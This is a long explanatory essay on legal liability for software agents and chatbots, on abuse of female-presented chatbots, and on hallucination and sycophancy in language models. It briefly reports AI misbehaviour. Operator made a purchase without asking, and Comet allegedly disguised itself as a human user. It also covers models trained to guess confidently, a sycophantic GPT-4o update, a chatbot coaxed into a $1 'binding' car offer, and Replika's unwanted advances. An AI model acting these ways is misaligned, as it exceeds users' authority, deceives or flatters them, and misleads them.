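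Giving a program a credit card and switching it on looks a lot like agreeing to what it buys. Radin (2000), in *Humans, Computers, and Binding Commitment*, pointed out that treating this as consent to any terms the program accepts, however unexpected, solves the puzzle of who agreed only by no longer requiring that someone understood the terms and chose them. Radin also disliked the phrase "electronic agent" because it makes a machine following instructions sound like a person making choices.

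An invented example helps compare the solutions lawyers proposed. Ana is planning a party and tells a shopping agent to buy 10 folding chairs at $20 each, but it orders 100. The shop's software accepts the order and charges her card $2,000, and no human sees the order until the chairs are delivered.

### The program as a tool

The simplest solution is to treat the program as a tool, so that whoever uses it answers for the results. Ana has to pay for 100 chairs, just as she would if she had typed the wrong number herself. She might have a claim against the company that made the software, but the shop keeps its money.

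Kerr compared this to the rule that people who sign a contract without reading it are bound by it, because others rely on their signatures. The rule also makes practical sense, because Ana chose the software and could have limited what it spent, while the shop couldn't have known that anything was wrong.

Kerr objected that the rule has no limit. He imagined a factory's purchasing program that had to keep supplies up, warehouse costs down and favoured suppliers happy. Sooner or later it would offer a deal that followed from its priorities but that nobody at the factory wanted. A rival might notice and accept. If a person had made the offer by mistake, a court could cancel the deal because the rival knew about the mistake. But if the law treats the offer as the owner's, and the program worked as designed, it's hard to say who was mistaken.

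Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether to other customers for about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. They found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades were valid and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. One judge dissented, arguing that any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The court applied the law of mistake to software, which Kerr had feared might be impossible.

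### The program as a person

At the other extreme, the law could treat the program as a person that makes its own contracts, as it already does with companies. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the best-known early discussion of the idea, Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to a machine trustee is that it couldn't compensate anyone if it did the job badly. Solum replied that it could carry insurance. He used these cases partly to work out what lawyers mean by a person, and was not proposing to give rights to the software of 1992.

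Another American lawyer, Curtis Karnow, turned the insurance idea into a scheme called the Turing Registry. Developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with the program's autonomy, and websites would refuse to deal with uncertified programs. Under this scheme, Ana would owe nothing, and the shop could claim its loss from the registry's insurance. Without insurance, the shop would have a claim only against the program, which has no money to pay it.

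Kerr thought the law should make something a legal person only if there was a good reason to. One possible reason was to protect a program's owner from deals the owner couldn't have foreseen. But it would be hard to decide which program was the person, since its code might change as it ran and be spread over several computers. A worldwide registry would be expensive, and he cited two other critics' point that traders willing to register their programs could sign an agreement with each other instead.

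Lawmakers have mostly sided with Kerr on this. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but decided in 2020 that this was unnecessary. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to AI.

### What the statutes settled

Legislators could let online shopping continue without solving the philosophical puzzle by declaring that contracts made by software are valid. In 1999, commissions in the United States and Canada drafted model laws that did so. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the US version, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act.

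The US Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Uniform Law Conference of Canada's Uniform Electronic Commerce Act provides more briefly that contracts can come from "the interaction of electronic agents" or from one program dealing with a human. The Government of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* (2000) follows the Canadian model, and the Government of Manitoba (2011) uses nearly the same words in its statute.

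The rule for mistakes in both model laws protects only humans who make an error while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose Ana had typed 100 into the shop's website herself, and the site had given her no chance to check or correct the order. She could cancel if she told the shop promptly, followed its reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and hadn't used them. She would lose that right if the site had shown her an "Are you sure?" page. Kerr predicted, probably correctly, that many people would click "yes" without looking.

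This rule doesn't help Ana when her own software makes the mistake. The US Act leaves errors by programs to the ordinary law of mistake, so a court would probably ask whether the shop knew or should have known of the mistake. Party organisers sometimes order 100 folding chairs, so Ana would probably have to pay.

Only one of the model laws that Kerr examined dealt directly with software errors. Under the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, two programs would not form a contract if their actions resulted from "electronic mistake", a term the drafters never defined. Radin criticised the law for stretching the idea of consent so far that machines could "assent". Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and it covered software and information, so it would not have applied to Ana's chairs.

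The official comments to the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognize that its approach could become outdated. They note that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they leave it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happens.

### Borrowing from the law of agency

Kerr preferred a middle course, based on the law that applies when one person acts for another, such as an estate agent or a company's buyer. The person who gives the instructions, called the principal, has to honour what the agent does within the authority given. Agents don't need the capacity to make contracts for themselves, and courts have long accepted that even a child can be an agent. Agency law covers only persons, so legislators would have to extend it to programs. But they could apply only the rules that protect the principal and the other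 party, without giving programs any rights or duties.

A court would first ask what Ana had authorised. She authorised 10 chairs, so the program had no actual authority to buy 100. It might still have had apparent authority, which depends on what Ana led the shop to believe. If she had linked the program to her account with a saved card and no spending limit, the shop could fairly assume the order was hers, and she would have to pay. If the shop's system had received a $250 limit with the order, she wouldn't have to. She could also approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, if she decided she wanted 100 chairs after all.

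Kerr saw a useful side effect of applying agency law to programs. A principal can't ratify an unauthorised deal if the other side didn't know the principal existed, so people who wanted to keep that option would have a reason to reveal that a program was acting for them.

His proposal has a weakness he didn't dwell on. Human agents who exceed their authority may have to compensate the other side, but a program can't. If Ana doesn't have to pay, the shop pays for delivering and collecting 90 unwanted chairs, unless it can recover the money from the software's maker.

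Years later, Kerr recalled the debate in the Canadian working group that led to Ontario's statute. His side had won the argument for the name "electronic agent" but lost the one against treating such programs as "mere instruments". He still thought it a great legal fiction to treat people who run these systems as having made the offers themselves, since they have no idea when the system will make an offer or on what terms. He also credited two later writers, Chopra and White, with developing the agency idea more carefully than he had.

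### The airline and its chatbot

The most famous chatbot case so far concerned wrong advice rather than a purchase made by a program. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for about C$1,640 and later applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

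In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of it against another.

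The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its side badly, without submitting the contract terms it was relying on or explaining how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place the month ChatGPT launched, so the chatbot was probably scripted.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires the company to have been careless. If someone writes a false line into a script, the carelessness is easy to find. But a company that had tested a language model thoroughly, corrected its known errors and warned customers could argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if the model still got a fare wrong.

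The Canadian statutes on electronic agents and the debate behind them had little to do with the result. Moffatt had a valid contract to buy the tickets, and the dispute was about what the chatbot had said beforehand. In their 2005 article on buddy bots, Steeves and Kerr had already complained that electronic commerce laws recognized bots' ability to make contracts but overlooked their growing ability to make statements that customers would trust.

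But companies don't have to honour everything a chatbot says. In December 2023 a customer persuaded a chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't sell the car, and no court ruled on the matter. If the customer had sued, he would almost certainly have lost, because he knew the dealer didn't intend to sell at that price. Kerr worried about customers snapping up offers like this, but ordinary contract law seems able to deal with this one.

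### Software with a credit card

Agents like those in the 1990s prototypes have now reached the public. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI accepted that Operator should have asked for confirmation first.

Under the tool rule, Fowler himself had bought the expensive eggs. Under Kerr's rule, Operator had authority to look for eggs but not to buy them, so whether Fowler had to pay would depend on what the delivery service could see. It saw an order from his own account with a saved card, so he would probably have had to pay under either rule. People rarely take such cases to court because a lawyer would cost more than the purchase and shops often give refunds.

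The biggest court case over shopping agents is about whether a shop has to allow them on its site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as a person using Chrome. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a user has the same permissions as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon because a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's, but an appeals court put the judge's order on hold.

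Perplexity's argument is essentially about agency, but the judge was applying laws against unauthorised access to computers, not contract law. Kerr's rules would give an agent a reason to identify itself to the shop, but he assumed the shop would want the agent's business. Amazon earns money from advertising to people who browse its pages, and software doesn't look at the advertisements.

Payment companies may put Kerr's idea into practice without a new statute. In September 2025 Google and a group of partners published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. A user signs a digital "mandate" that describes what the agent may buy, and the shop and the payment company can check it. A mandate for 10 chairs would have stopped Ana's order before the van was loaded. It would also give a court clear evidence of the agent's authority, but only if the software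 that drafted it had recorded Ana's wishes correctly.

### When nobody is arguing about a contract

Lawyers in the 1990s focused on contracts because traders needed to know that online deals would be enforceable. Their solutions worked well enough that few people now dispute whether software can make a valid purchase. But most of the serious lawsuits over chatbots are about injury, defamation and false statements, and the people suing may have no contract with the company.

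Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist in 2023 that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters hadn't been using ChatGPT, so the rules on contracts between users and companies didn't apply. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google, alleging that an AI-generated search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would make its case stronger than Walters's.

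In all these cases a company built or ran the chatbot, and a court can easily conclude that the company has to answer for it. The harder question is how high a standard the company has to meet, and that depends on what the chatbot's words are:

- If they are part of a **product**, the maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful.
- If they are a **service**, the injured person usually has to prove that the provider was careless.
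- If they are **speech**, the constitutional protection of free speech may limit or defeat the claim, and a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

The same reply can plausibly fall under all three headings. In the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, a federal judge treated the design of Character.AI's app as a product, while OpenAI insists that ChatGPT is a service.

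The warning that responsibility would be unclear has therefore proved correct, but the confusion came from programs that talked, not from programs that made deals, as Kerr and his colleagues had expected. Karnow came closer, since he designed his registry mainly for injuries, where it can be hard to prove which piece of software caused the harm. Kerr conceded in a footnote that such a registry might be needed one day, but thought that the day had "not yet arrived".

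Some lawmakers have started to remove the uncertainty. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. The European Union has revised its product liability rules so that software, including AI, counts as a product. The new rules apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, and cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They wouldn't help people like Walters or Moffatt, because they don't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses.

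### The FTC and Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive practices whatever a business sells, so it doesn't have to wait for courts to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the investigation had begun that summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

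Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The subpoenas go further than the FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots, but they are demands for evidence, not findings that either company broke the law.

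Congress is considering the SAFE AI Act, which would address the question more directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Kerr suggested in 1999 that the developer, rather than the user, might sometimes be the right one to pay when software malfunctioned. The draft's liability clause would partly do this, but it covers only third parties. If it works as Transformer describes, the shop that delivered 100 chairs might have a claim against the company that made Ana's shopping agent, but Ana might not, because she was using the agent.

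## What did the abuse of female-presented chatbots foretell?

In the 2000s, a few researchers studied how people treated chatbots and found that users often insulted them and made sexual remarks. They suspected that users did this more when a company gave its chatbot the name and face of a young woman, as many companies did.

### Nicole, Katie and Anna

Companies seem to have usually chosen women for their customer-service chatbots. NativeMinds had Nicole, Dove had Katie and Ikea had Anna. ELLEgirlBuddy's makers wrote it as a 16-year-old girl. On one day in May 2010, five of the seven human-looking chatbots advertised in one directory were female. *Types of Embodiment*, which analysed a larger collection from Chatbots.org, counted 531 female human avatars, 31 of them wearing headsets like call-centre workers. But Coca-Cola's job adviser was Hank, and a former user recalled in Motherboard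 that SmarterChild avoided the question when people asked its sex.

Some developers admitted that they chose female personas because of stereotypes about women, such as patience and helpfulness. Microsoft used a different stereotype for Ms. Dewey, its promotional search engine, which featured videos of an actress making suggestive remarks and handling props such as a whip.

The title of Ian Kerr's 2004 article, "Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce", seems to refer to this use of attractive women to sell things. "Californication" is a Red Hot Chili Peppers song about the fantasies that Hollywood exports. Darling's review at Jotwell mentions that the article opens and closes with the band's lyrics and includes a flirtation with Nicole. Kerr's legal argument was about protecting the customers these "babes" lured in. The researchers who read chatbot logs were more interested in what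 customers typed to the bots.

### One day of Jabberwacky's logs

The best-known logs came from Jabberwacky, a chatbot that the British developer Rollo Carpenter put online in 1997 for entertainment. It stored what people typed and reused their lines when a later conversation seemed similar, so it often claimed to be human, as most of its users had. Carpenter filtered out most of the obscenities.

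Antonella De Angeli, a lecturer at the University of Manchester, and Carpenter analysed the logs for 22 November 2004 in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*. They took all 103 conversations with more than 20 messages from the user, added 43 shorter ones at random, and dropped ten that were mostly not in English. They reduced the users' words to stems, so that "insulted" and "insulting" would count as one, and kept the common verbs, nouns and adjectives, which left 147 stems. They then sorted the offensive ones into sexual harassment and "injuries", meaning attacks on the program's honesty or intelligence.

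About 10% of the stems were offensive. The F-word appeared 70 times, compared with 86 for "love". Users typed "liar" 22 times, often because Jabberwacky had contradicted itself, and "stupid" 19 times. Fourteen conversations were mainly about hard-core sex. Jabberwacky kept changing the subject in these, but the users still averaged about ten messages each.

Tysome, reporting the work in Times Higher Education, wrote that 10% of the words people used were offensive, but that figure describes a short list of common stems, not the share of messages that were abusive. The sample included every long conversation but only some of the short ones, and a word count can't distinguish a threat from a teenager typing rude words to see what happens. Jabberwacky wasn't presented as a woman, so its logs couldn't show whether a female persona made the abuse worse.

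De Angeli and Carpenter thought the abuse reflected an unequal relationship, in which users saw themselves as masters. One user ordered the program to give its name and called it a "liar slave" when it wouldn't. De Angeli told Tysome that people sometimes seemed to feel that machines threatened humanity and had to "be put in their place", though others treated the chatbot like a new friend. People had been less abusive in an earlier study, in which De Angeli asked them to chat with a bot for a week and hand in their logs. People behave better when they know a researcher will read the conversation, which is a good reason to trust the public logs over laboratory studies.

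De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, used the Jabberwacky findings against Reeves and Nass, whose experiments had shown people being polite to computers. They argued that users treat a talking computer as something between an object and a person. Reeves and Nass could fairly reply that anonymous people are also vile to each other online. If so, the abuse in the logs reflects anonymity, and users may still be applying human social rules to the machine, namely the worse ones they follow with anonymous strangers.

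### Did the persona's sex matter?

Sheryl Brahnam, of Missouri State University, and De Angeli tested this in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (2012), using logs from nine chatbots. Three had male bodies on screen, three had female bodies, one had a robot body, and two had a male or female identity but no body. Using a dictionary of sexual slang and insults they compiled for the study, they found that users directed more sexual remarks and swear words at the female chatbots. The sex of the persona affected the style of the conversations more than their topics.

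The nine chatbots also had different scripts, though, and some may have prompted more abuse than others. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse towards three later systems, has the same weakness. The system with a female name and voice drew significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than one with no sign of gender. It also drew more than a version of ELIZA, which has a woman's name but no voice, so a name alone may not have much effect. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of all the abuse, sexism 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12%.

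An experiment that changes only the label avoids the problem of different scripts. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Betraying a partner who cooperates gives the highest score, but both do badly if both betray. Players exploited partners labelled as female AI more than those labelled as women. Betraying someone in a game isn't harassment, but the result makes it more likely that the persona itself was part of the cause of the abuse in the chat logs.

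How human the program seems may matter too. Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck (2021) analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, Carpenter's successor to Jabberwacky, and found that users were more aggressive and made more sexual comments when it seemed more human. This suggests that companies that make their chatbots more lifelike will see users abuse them more.

### Comebacks

Companies dealt with abuse mainly by writing jokes. SmarterChild's comebacks for people who swore at it came from a "profanity handler", which matched messages against a database of swear words. Hsu quotes one comeback, "are all humans so rude?" The flaw in funny replies is that people will swear at the bot to get more of them.

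SmarterChild's founders knew that the abuse was often misogynistic, even though the chatbot wasn't presented as female. Peter Levitan told Motherboard that "we were very conscious about things that were misogynist", but he didn't describe any rule that resulted. Other chatbots gave worse replies than jokes. Monique, a chatbot from a firm called Conversive, replied "Perhaps" when a user kept asking for sex, presumably because nobody had written a refusal.

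Later research suggests that a plain refusal works better, at least to onlookers. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), people who rated possible replies to abusive messages consistently gave polite refusals high scores. The messages came from 600,000 conversations with an assistant, about 5% of which contained abuse, mostly sexual. That sample is probably a better guide to ordinary users than Jabberwacky's one day of logs, although its keyword search would miss insults that use no rude words.

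### Does it hurt anybody?

The critics claimed that users who abused chatbots might harm themselves by getting used to cruelty, and might also harm women by practising contempt on something that looks and talks like a woman. Bentley University quotes Brahnam's version of the second claim, that practising abuse on agents "lends itself to real world abuse".

De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, sets out the debate over the abuse of chatbots. The philosopher Blay Whitby wanted professional codes for computer scientists to address the abuse of humanlike machines, because such abuse might desensitise the people who commit it. Alan Dix argued from Christian ethics that if an artificial pet can teach a child to care, a machine that encourages cruelty can harm the user's character. De Angeli added that companies tend to design their female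 agents to be attractive, and asked whether the stereotypes these agents reinforce would affect real women online.

Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, called the worry about abused robots sentimental, arguing that a robot can't suffer and that engineers learn from treating machines roughly. A New Statesman writer argued similarly that most people who talk dirty to Siri just want to hear it say a rude word. The Motherboard journalist had used SmarterChild as a "verbal punching bag" at about 11, while older children at school were bullying him. He thought of it as a way to vent without hurting anyone.

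Thimbleby's argument settles whether the program is a victim, but Whitby's claim was about the user, and only evidence can settle that. The comparison with violent video games, which Whitby's side drew, doesn't help much because researchers dispute the effects of those too. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, from 2018, looked at 40 Twitter users who had written to one of two famous robots, and found that those who insulted the robot were also more abusive in their other tweets. This doesn't settle Whitby's claim either, because practice on the robot could have made them more abusive, or they could have been abusive already.

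### Siri stops blushing

UNESCO took up the stereotype argument in its 2019 report on voice assistants, *I'd Blush if I Could*. The title was Siri's old reply to a user who called it a bitch. According to the New Statesman (2021), UNESCO advised companies to hire more diverse teams, stop making assistants "female by default", and program them to discourage insults about gender.

Some companies changed their assistants. Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English in 2021. The Brazilian bank Bradesco counted about 95,000 offensive or sexually harassing messages to its assistant BIA in 2020. It then had BIA start replying that such words were unacceptable towards it or anyone else. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not presented as male or female when people type to them, so critics largely got what they wanted on general assistants.

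Some companion chatbots are still presented as women, and some users still abuse them. ISPR's *Men are creating AI girlfriends and then verbally abusing them* (2022) republished a Futurism report on Replika users who posted their abuse of their AI partners on Reddit. One man said he berated his whenever "she would try and speak up". In July 2025 xAI added Ani, an animated young woman in a short black dress, to its Grok app. Ani flirted with paying subscribers and would appear in lingerie once they had chatted enough to raise their relationship score. She was more openly sexualized than Nicole, the earlier chatbot Kerr discussed.

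A modern chatbot's persona also affects both its appearance and its replies. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) assigned language models the role of a boyfriend or girlfriend and found that this significantly altered their replies, sometimes in stereotyped ways. A writer had to put a stereotype into Nicole's script, but a language model can reproduce one from its training text without anyone asking for it.

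Users still abuse chatbots, but chatbots now also abuse users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined the descriptions that people write for companion characters. Among popular characters, 22% of the descriptions mentioned violence, more often by the character against the user. Many users presumably choose this, as readers choose dark romance novels. But *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) collected complaints from Replika users that the chatbot had made unwanted sexual advances and ignored requests to stop.

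### Does it change how people treat each other?

About a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one, according to a survey report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). That includes people who swore once when a chatbot made a mistake, which is far from harassment.

There is much less evidence on whether the habit spreads. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions that tolerate abuse and subordination may lead users to see both as normal, but this is a theory. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated abuse in its study of how chatbots affect violence against women and girls.

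The closest thing to a test is *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), in which Americans who supervise other people at work used ChatGPT to draft a toy company's statement about a product that had made children ill. The researchers told some participants to blame ChatGPT for its drafts and say it should be ashamed, some to praise it, some to get angry and some to stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email, without AI, to an invented subordinate called Jamie who had forgotten a safety test.

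Two raters who didn't know which group each email came from scored the 151 emails from 1 to 5. Hostility averaged 2.08 among people who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.21 among those who had praised it. Disappointment averaged 2.78 and 1.61, respectively.

The tone people take with a chatbot can therefore carry over to a person, at least for a few minutes. But the significant differences were between blaming and praising, so praise may have made people kinder to Jamie, and blame may have had no effect. The participants were also following instructions, ChatGPT had no female persona, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone was still ruder the next day. No study has yet shown that people who abuse a female chatbot go on to treat women worse. The critics were right that female personas would attract sexual abuse, but their larger warning about what this would do to women has not been confirmed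 so far.

### Letting the model end the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models the ability to end a conversation in its chat app. Anthropic meant the feature for "rare, extreme cases" in which a user keeps being abusive or asking for seriously harmful material after the model has tried to change the subject. It told the models not to end a conversation when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others.

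Anthropic said its main reason was the model's possible welfare. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, but that an easy precaution was worth taking in case it does. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when users persistently sought harmful content. A model trained on human writing could produce distressed text without feeling anything, so this is weak evidence of suffering.

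Most early critics didn't make this argument. De Angeli wrote that the ethics of abusing chatbots was of interest only if the abuse might harm the user, and Thimbleby would presumably call Anthropic's reason sentimental too. Whitby came closest, by asking what rules might protect artificial agents.

Ending a chat does little to protect people, because the user can immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Companies that sell companion chatbots also have a reason not to copy the measure, since a customer whose girlfriend character stops replying may cancel the subscription.

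## Which of today's problems did the early record miss, and why?

Language models make up facts, agree with users who are wrong, and sometimes go along with delusions in long conversations. The early critics of chatbots wrote almost nothing about these problems. Nearly everyone who sold, studied or criticised chatbots before 2010 assumed that a bad answer could be fixed by hand, because a person had written, or at least chosen, everything a bot could say. For example, when a chatbot called Monique answered "Perhaps" to a user who kept asking for sex, its maker could fix the problem by writing a refusal. No one writes or chooses everything a language model can say.

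### Somebody wrote every line

In a 2004 paper on contracts for emotion sensors, Reynolds and Picard stated the assumption that designers are to blame when computers treat users badly. They argued that machines lack free will and "largely carry out their designer's choices", and cited Batya Friedman's interviews with computer science students. Three-quarters of the students said that computers make decisions, but only 21% held a computer morally responsible for errors. One explained that a computer's decisions were ones "that somebody else made before".

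Sellers thought the same way. Timothy Kay, who built SmarterChild's first prototype, describes its replies as "curated", according to Hsu.

Critics assumed that a bot said only what its designer chose, so they looked for danger in the designer's motives. Companies wanted sales, data and young customers, and most of the early warnings are about those things. Accidents seemed minor, since somebody could always delete the line that caused them.

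Jabberwacky was an exception to the scripted replies of the period, because it repeated what earlier users had typed. De Angeli and Carpenter counted calling the program a liar as abuse, but the users who did so had a point, because it kept making false statements that nobody had chosen for it.

### Microsoft's Tay

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old woman. Slater (2022) recounts in *Chatbots* that conversations with users, some of them from the message board 4chan, led it to post neo-Nazi messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline. When the company's Santa bot brought up oral sex in 2007, staff could find the wording in its script, but nobody at Microsoft had written what Tay posted.

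Tay made the new kind of failure famous. Because hostile users had set out to corrupt it, it was easy to miss that assistants could also fail when people politely asked ordinary questions, as today's do.

### Made-up facts

A language model picks words that are likely to come next. For a well-known fact, the likely words are usually the true ones. For an obscure scientist's date of birth, the model may have seen the date once or never, but it can learn from millions of other examples that a date belongs there. It can then write a fluent sentence with the wrong date.

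*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations are statistically inevitable in the first stage of training wherever a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones. It attributes their persistence after later training to the way developers test models. Most tests give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 marks on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores get models that guess. If a wrong answer lost one mark, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and guessing would beat leaving a blank only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

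AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, marks answers in this stricter way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

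The leading models differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting in November 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

A good model can have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right. The overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must get about 12% wrong and refuse or half-answer the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%, although it gets only about one hard question in eight wrong. A model that refused nearly everything would have a far lower hallucination rate but would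 be useless.

The rates also depend heavily on the test, so a figure means little unless the test is named. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those rates came from an older version of the test with easier questions, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company lowered the figure to 2% within hours. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were plainly measuring different things.

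Users often can't tell which answers are guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. On that study's questions, 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong.

The same study gave models questions that left out essential information. Models answered anyway in 471 cases, and mentioned the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27 of them. The 2001 bot SmarterChild asked which "Java" a user meant, so on that one question it behaved better than many of its successors.

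### Agreeing with the user

The early researchers knew from Reeves and Nass's experiments that people like flattery, even from a computer, but they didn't foresee that users' liking for it would change the machine. A scripted compliment stayed the same however much users enjoyed it, unless a writer decided to add more.

Training on ratings removes the writer from this process. Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan with an obvious flaw, and the assistant produces one reply that points out the flaw and another that praises the plan. If raters choose the praise even slightly more often, a model trained to predict their choices will give praise a slightly higher score, and the assistant will learn to produce more of it, whether or not anyone wants it to flatter users.

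The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, and soon withdrew, was such a case. The company described it in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change in the update, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

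The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it decided to trust the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and restored the older version over the next day or so. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

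Users would respond enthusiastically to a sycophantic model, so a company can't detect sycophancy by asking people whether they like its assistant.

Later work suggests that ratings are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of three large collections of human judgments about chatbot replies, found only a weak preference for agreeable replies. In the collection where it was strongest, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

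One worrying exception was a public site where users vote for the better of two replies. When someone had made an unfounded claim about a moral or personal matter, voters favoured agreement by 23 percentage points. The same measure was slightly negative in a dataset that recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values. People may be more willing to reward flattery when they rate their own conversations, which would fit what OpenAI found with its thumbs-up button.

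Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, the largest effect they measured. Steeves and Kerr had worried that a chatbot company would use such profiles to help advertisers, but they didn't consider that a profile might make the chatbot less honest with the person it described.

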